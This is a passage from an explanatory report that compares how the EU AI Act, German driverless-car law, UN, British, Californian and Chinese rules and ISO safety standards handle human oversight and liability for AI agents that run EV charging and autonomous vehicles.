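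- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article qualifies this list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no response time. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification. A high-risk charging agent could therefore comply even if no one approved any of the charging currents it sets.

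Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to stop the system that leaves it in a safe state, which can take more than halting the agent. A button that halted the agent but also switched off the cooling would not leave a hot battery in a safe state. The requirement on automation bias is much weaker, because a supervisor can be aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system and still approve a bad command. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often the overseer catches errors.

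Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*, Agent Liability EU interprets this as requiring named people with documented competence and an escalation path. That would be good practice, but it goes further than the article's wording.

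The application dates have moved. High-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most uses. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

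- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I

### Cars, chargers and grid batteries under the AI Act

Article 14 will not apply directly to cars when the high-risk duties for Annex I products start in August 2028. The EU's vehicle approval laws are in Section B of the annex, and Article 2 of the act exempts products in that section from most of those duties, including Article 14. The Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. A carmaker will therefore have to follow Article 14's requirements only to the extent that a later vehicle regulation includes them.

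Charging stations and grid batteries are not vehicles, but AI agents that control them might fall under Annex III, which covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, among other services. Whether it applies depends on whether the agent helps to supply electricity and whether it is a safety component.

The second test is hard to apply because the act describes safety components in two different ways. Its definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, but its introductory text on critical infrastructure describes systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and aren't needed for the service to function. A charging controller may meet the definition without fitting the description in the introductory text.

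| Agent | Likely position under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Divides 200 kilowatts among forty cars at the depot | Outside. The depot consumes electricity, and a circuit breaker protects its connection |
| Controls 10,000 public chargers to save money | Uncertain. At 11 kilowatts each, switching them all at once would change demand by 110 megawatts |
| Buys and sells power for a grid battery | Probably outside, unless its failure could endanger people |
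| Detects overheating in a grid battery and disconnects the unit | Probably inside. Its purpose is to protect people and equipment |

Staff at the Victorian Big Battery unknowingly switched off a protection. An AI system doing the same job as that protection would belong in the last row of the table, and its duties would not start until December 2027.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), which parliament last amended in May 2026, gives a "technical supervisor" authority over a driverless car. The supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the car during operation and approve its manoeuvres. The car must be able to drive without continuous supervision, so the supervisor mainly responds to requests.

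If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, the procedure is:

1. The car enters a minimal risk condition. It stops in the safest place possible and turns on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes a way to continue and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and releases it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic.
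4. The car carries out the manoeuvre.

In some other situations the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre. The car must check it and, if it would endanger people, refuse it and return to a minimal risk condition. The car must also return to that condition if it loses its radio link. Passengers can deactivate the car too.

The data condition in step 3 is a valuable protection for supervisors, who have no duty to release a manoeuvre if they can't tell from the screen whether it is safe. The condition on the duty to deactivate is less helpful, because that duty begins when the car indicates that deactivation is necessary. If the car's software misses the problem, the supervisor has no specific duty to discover it.

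The act requires the supervisor to deactivate the car "without delay" and the car to send its requests with "sufficient" time in reserve, but it does not quantify either term. The supervisor's duties and qualifications also do not include a limit on how many cars one person may supervise.

The accompanying ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), requires the supervisor to have a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. The supervisor may use helpers who have at least three years' experience in transport or the vehicle trade. Helpers must be trained at least once a year, and the training must end in a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions, similar to the test alarms that a depot could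 use to assess its own staff.

The ordinance also requires the supervisor, before ending a minimal risk condition, to investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and to document the result. If a defect was the cause, the supervisor must drive the car manually until the defect is permanently fixed. Manual driving from outside the car is allowed only at walking pace and from no more than six metres away, so somebody usually has to go to the car. If the stopped car endangers traffic, it must be removed first and the incident investigated afterwards using the stored data.

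Responsibility for failure rests mainly with the vehicle's keeper. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that the keeper is liable for damage from the vehicle's operation even when not at fault. A technical defect generally doesn't excuse the keeper, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty and, unlike an ordinary driver, isn't presumed to be at fault.

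This protection may also cover damage caused by a parked car. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a fire caused by a technical defect in a parked car as damage from the car's operation. If a fire in car 17 spread to a neighbour's building, the neighbour might therefore recover the loss without proving that the supervisor made a mistake.

The system has had little use so far. The research service found that by May 2026 neither driverless cars nor cars that drive themselves with a driver on standby had reached the German market in significant numbers. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom calls for lighter rules, arguing that duplicate checks and over-prescriptive requirements add work without adding safety. Its objection to checking the same vehicle capability twice is reasonable, but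 that objection is much harder to apply to an inquiry before restarting a defective car.

### The UN, Britain, California and China

The new UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, focuses on the manufacturer. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises its main requirements. The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and the manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a documented argument backed by tests. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and be able to shut the driving system down remotely. After a remote shutdown, the system must stay off until its authorisation is restored.

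According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. A proposal described there would distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in the second version. Without those definitions, two companies could give their staff very different powers and both call the work remote support.

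Regulation No. 185 can't take effect until the objection period ends in late January 2027. Under the United Nations notice, a country can accept the regulation without applying it from the start. A parallel global technical regulation covers countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which would each have to write it into national law.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two roles for companies. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody on board could take over. The act makes an organisation responsible for oversight, and that organisation must then find the staff, whereas German law assigns oversight to a qualified individual. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027.

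California has set specific deadlines where other places use words like "promptly". Besides the 30-second limit for answering first responders, state law since July 2026 has given companies two minutes to direct their cars away from an area that emergency officials have closed. These deadlines respond to what went wrong in San Francisco and protect emergency crews, but they don't cover how soon an assistant must answer a car that is waiting for advice. Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

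Unlike the others, China's transport ministry has limited the number of cars each person can oversee. Its trial guidelines from December 2023 allow remote safety officers for fully automated taxis if the city government agrees, with at least one officer for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, and the forty-car depot would need 14.

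Such staffing is expensive, but it would have shortened the waits during the San Francisco outage. In the earlier calculation, 70 assistants needed almost six minutes to answer 829 simultaneous requests. An officer with three cars would need 90 seconds to answer a request from each. However, a staffing ratio can't ensure that the answers are right.

| Rules | Who oversees | Main power | Time limit | Who answers for failure | Status in December 2026 |
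|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned by the deployer | Override or stop the system | None | Provider and deployer, each for their own duties | Not yet applicable |
| Germany | A qualified technical supervisor | Release manoeuvres; deactivate the car | "Without delay" | Keeper without fault; supervisor if at fault | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | No defined remote assistant | Remote termination | None for remote assistance | Mainly the manufacturer | Not in force |
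| Britain | A licensed operator | Detect and respond to problems | Left to later rules | Authorised entity and operator | Full scheme not yet in force |
| California | The company and its remote staff | Communicate with the car; redirect the fleet | 30 seconds for emergency calls; two minutes to redirect cars | Manufacturer | In force |
| China | A remote safety officer for some taxis | Monitor and intervene | None, but no more than three cars per officer | Mainly the operating company | Trial guidelines |

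### What safety standards add

A standard is a technical document that companies can choose to follow. It becomes legally important when a law refers to it, a contract requires it or a court uses it to judge whether a company was careful enough. For example, Germany's ordinance accepts compliance with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, as proof that a manufacturer used the state of the art for several requirements on driverless cars. A manufacturer can still try to prove this another way.

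Under ISO 26262, engineers designing battery control work from the hazard to the design. They identify what could go wrong, such as charging a full pack, and set a safety goal, such as preventing overcharge. They then rate the risk and assign the goal to parts of the system that can meet the required safety level. They must also show that any less rigorously developed part running alongside can't interfere with those parts.

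It would be hard to show that a language model meets the strictest level, so the sensible design leaves overcharge protection to the BMS. If the agent can write to the BMS, engineers must either treat the agent as part of the safety function or put another barrier between the two.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals more directly with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensors aren't good enough for the situation, such as when a cell detector misses car 17's fault even though no component has broken.

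Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers of such a detector would:

- derive its safety requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle
- define the conditions it must handle, such as cell chemistry, age and temperature
- show that the training and test data represent those conditions
- argue, with evidence, that the remaining errors are acceptable
- keep checking its performance once customers use it

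These steps address several weaknesses of the published battery agents, such as the use of the same starting temperature, 25 °C, in all the fast-charging study's simulations. But the specification lets developers decide whether a human should approve anything. It is also written for AI inside production vehicles, so an agent that a depot operator runs in the cloud is at best a borderline case.

### Responsibility without enough time

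Mandatory oversight gives someone the authority to stop the system when its own checks fail, and it requires a person or company to explain what happened after an accident. Without such a duty, the manufacturer, software supplier and fleet operator could blame one another. Requiring a company to provide and pay for a supervisor also makes it harder to cut staff until nobody can respond.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the act relies on oversight without evidence that it works. There is some evidence, since people in the approval experiments blocked some harmful actions. But most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous command through, so a law can't assume that a person with a stop button will press it when needed.

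The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described a further danger, which she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

The Tempe crash is the usual example of a human overseer's legal liability, though the blame is hard to divide between the operator and Uber. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Holding the operator partly responsible seems fair, because the operator had been looking at a phone, but Uber had designed the job and assigned only one person to do it.

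The depot offers a much clearer case of unfair blame. Suppose that, after the faulty update described earlier, car 17's real alarm is hidden among forty alarms. Its pack ignites after an hour, while the supervisor is reviewing the twelfth alarm. The supervisor had the authority to stop the charge and worked without a break, but had no way of knowing which alarm to open first. A rule that made the supervisor responsible for every battery would punish the person who had the least control over the update or the staffing.

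German law works better than a duty to supervise alone would. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that the supervisor's tasks are done and provide suitable rooms and computer systems. Because the keeper's liability doesn't depend on fault, a victim can receive compensation without proof that the supervisor was careless. A court can then consider separately whether the supervisor had a warning, usable data, enough time and a working control.

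The EU's new product liability directive will also expose software makers to more claims. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person could therefore bring a claim against the manufacturer of a defective charging agent, even if a human was supposed to be supervising it.

### Battery decisions outside the driving rules

Germany's supervisor has duties while a car operates in an approved area of public road. At ten past two, car 17 is standing in a private yard with its driving system idle. The nearest legal duties cover only parts of what the agent might do next:

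| Decision about car 17 | Nearest duty | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Continue charging | Germany's daily check before service | Nobody has to look before the morning |
| Dismiss a battery warning | The German supervisor's duty to assess the car's status signals | A fault that doesn't yet affect driving may not produce such a signal |
| Raise the BMS current limit remotely | UN and Chinese rules on software updates | No named person has to approve the new limit |
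| Restart the battery after a charging stop | Germany's inquiry before a car leaves a minimal risk condition | The inquiry follows a driving stop, not a charging stop |
| Drive away from the other cars | Rules for driverless vehicles | The rules may not apply in a private yard |

The daily check could help with the first case, but only by chance. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's list of items to check includes brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and safety-related electronic systems. The BMS could count as one of these systems, but the list doesn't name the battery. A quick check of warning lights would also miss a cell that lags slightly behind its neighbours.

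Existing rules cover remote changes to battery limits better. UN Regulation No. 156, which governs vehicle software updates, includes changes to configuration parameters in its definition of an update. A new maximum current in the battery management system could therefore fall under the manufacturer's update controls, while an ordinary five-minute charging command would not. China's industry and market regulators tightened their rules in February 2025. Manufacturers must file updates with the authorities before sending them to cars and may not use them to conceal defects. An agent that adjusted limits every night would be hard to accommodate under either set of rules unless the manufacturer had fixed and documented the permitted range beforehand.

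Driving rules can work against battery safety. Germany's ordinance requires a driverless car with a defect to reach its stopping place in an emergency mode, at walking pace once it has slowed down. At 5 km/h, the car would cover about 420 metres in the five minutes between a thermal runaway warning and a possible fire, which may not be enough to get out of a one-kilometre tunnel. The act refers to the safest possible place, which gives the manufacturer a reason to consider fire when choosing where the car should stop. But the act's definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a standstill with hazard lights. The definition doesn't mention the battery's temperature, its cooling or whether anyone is still receiving its data.
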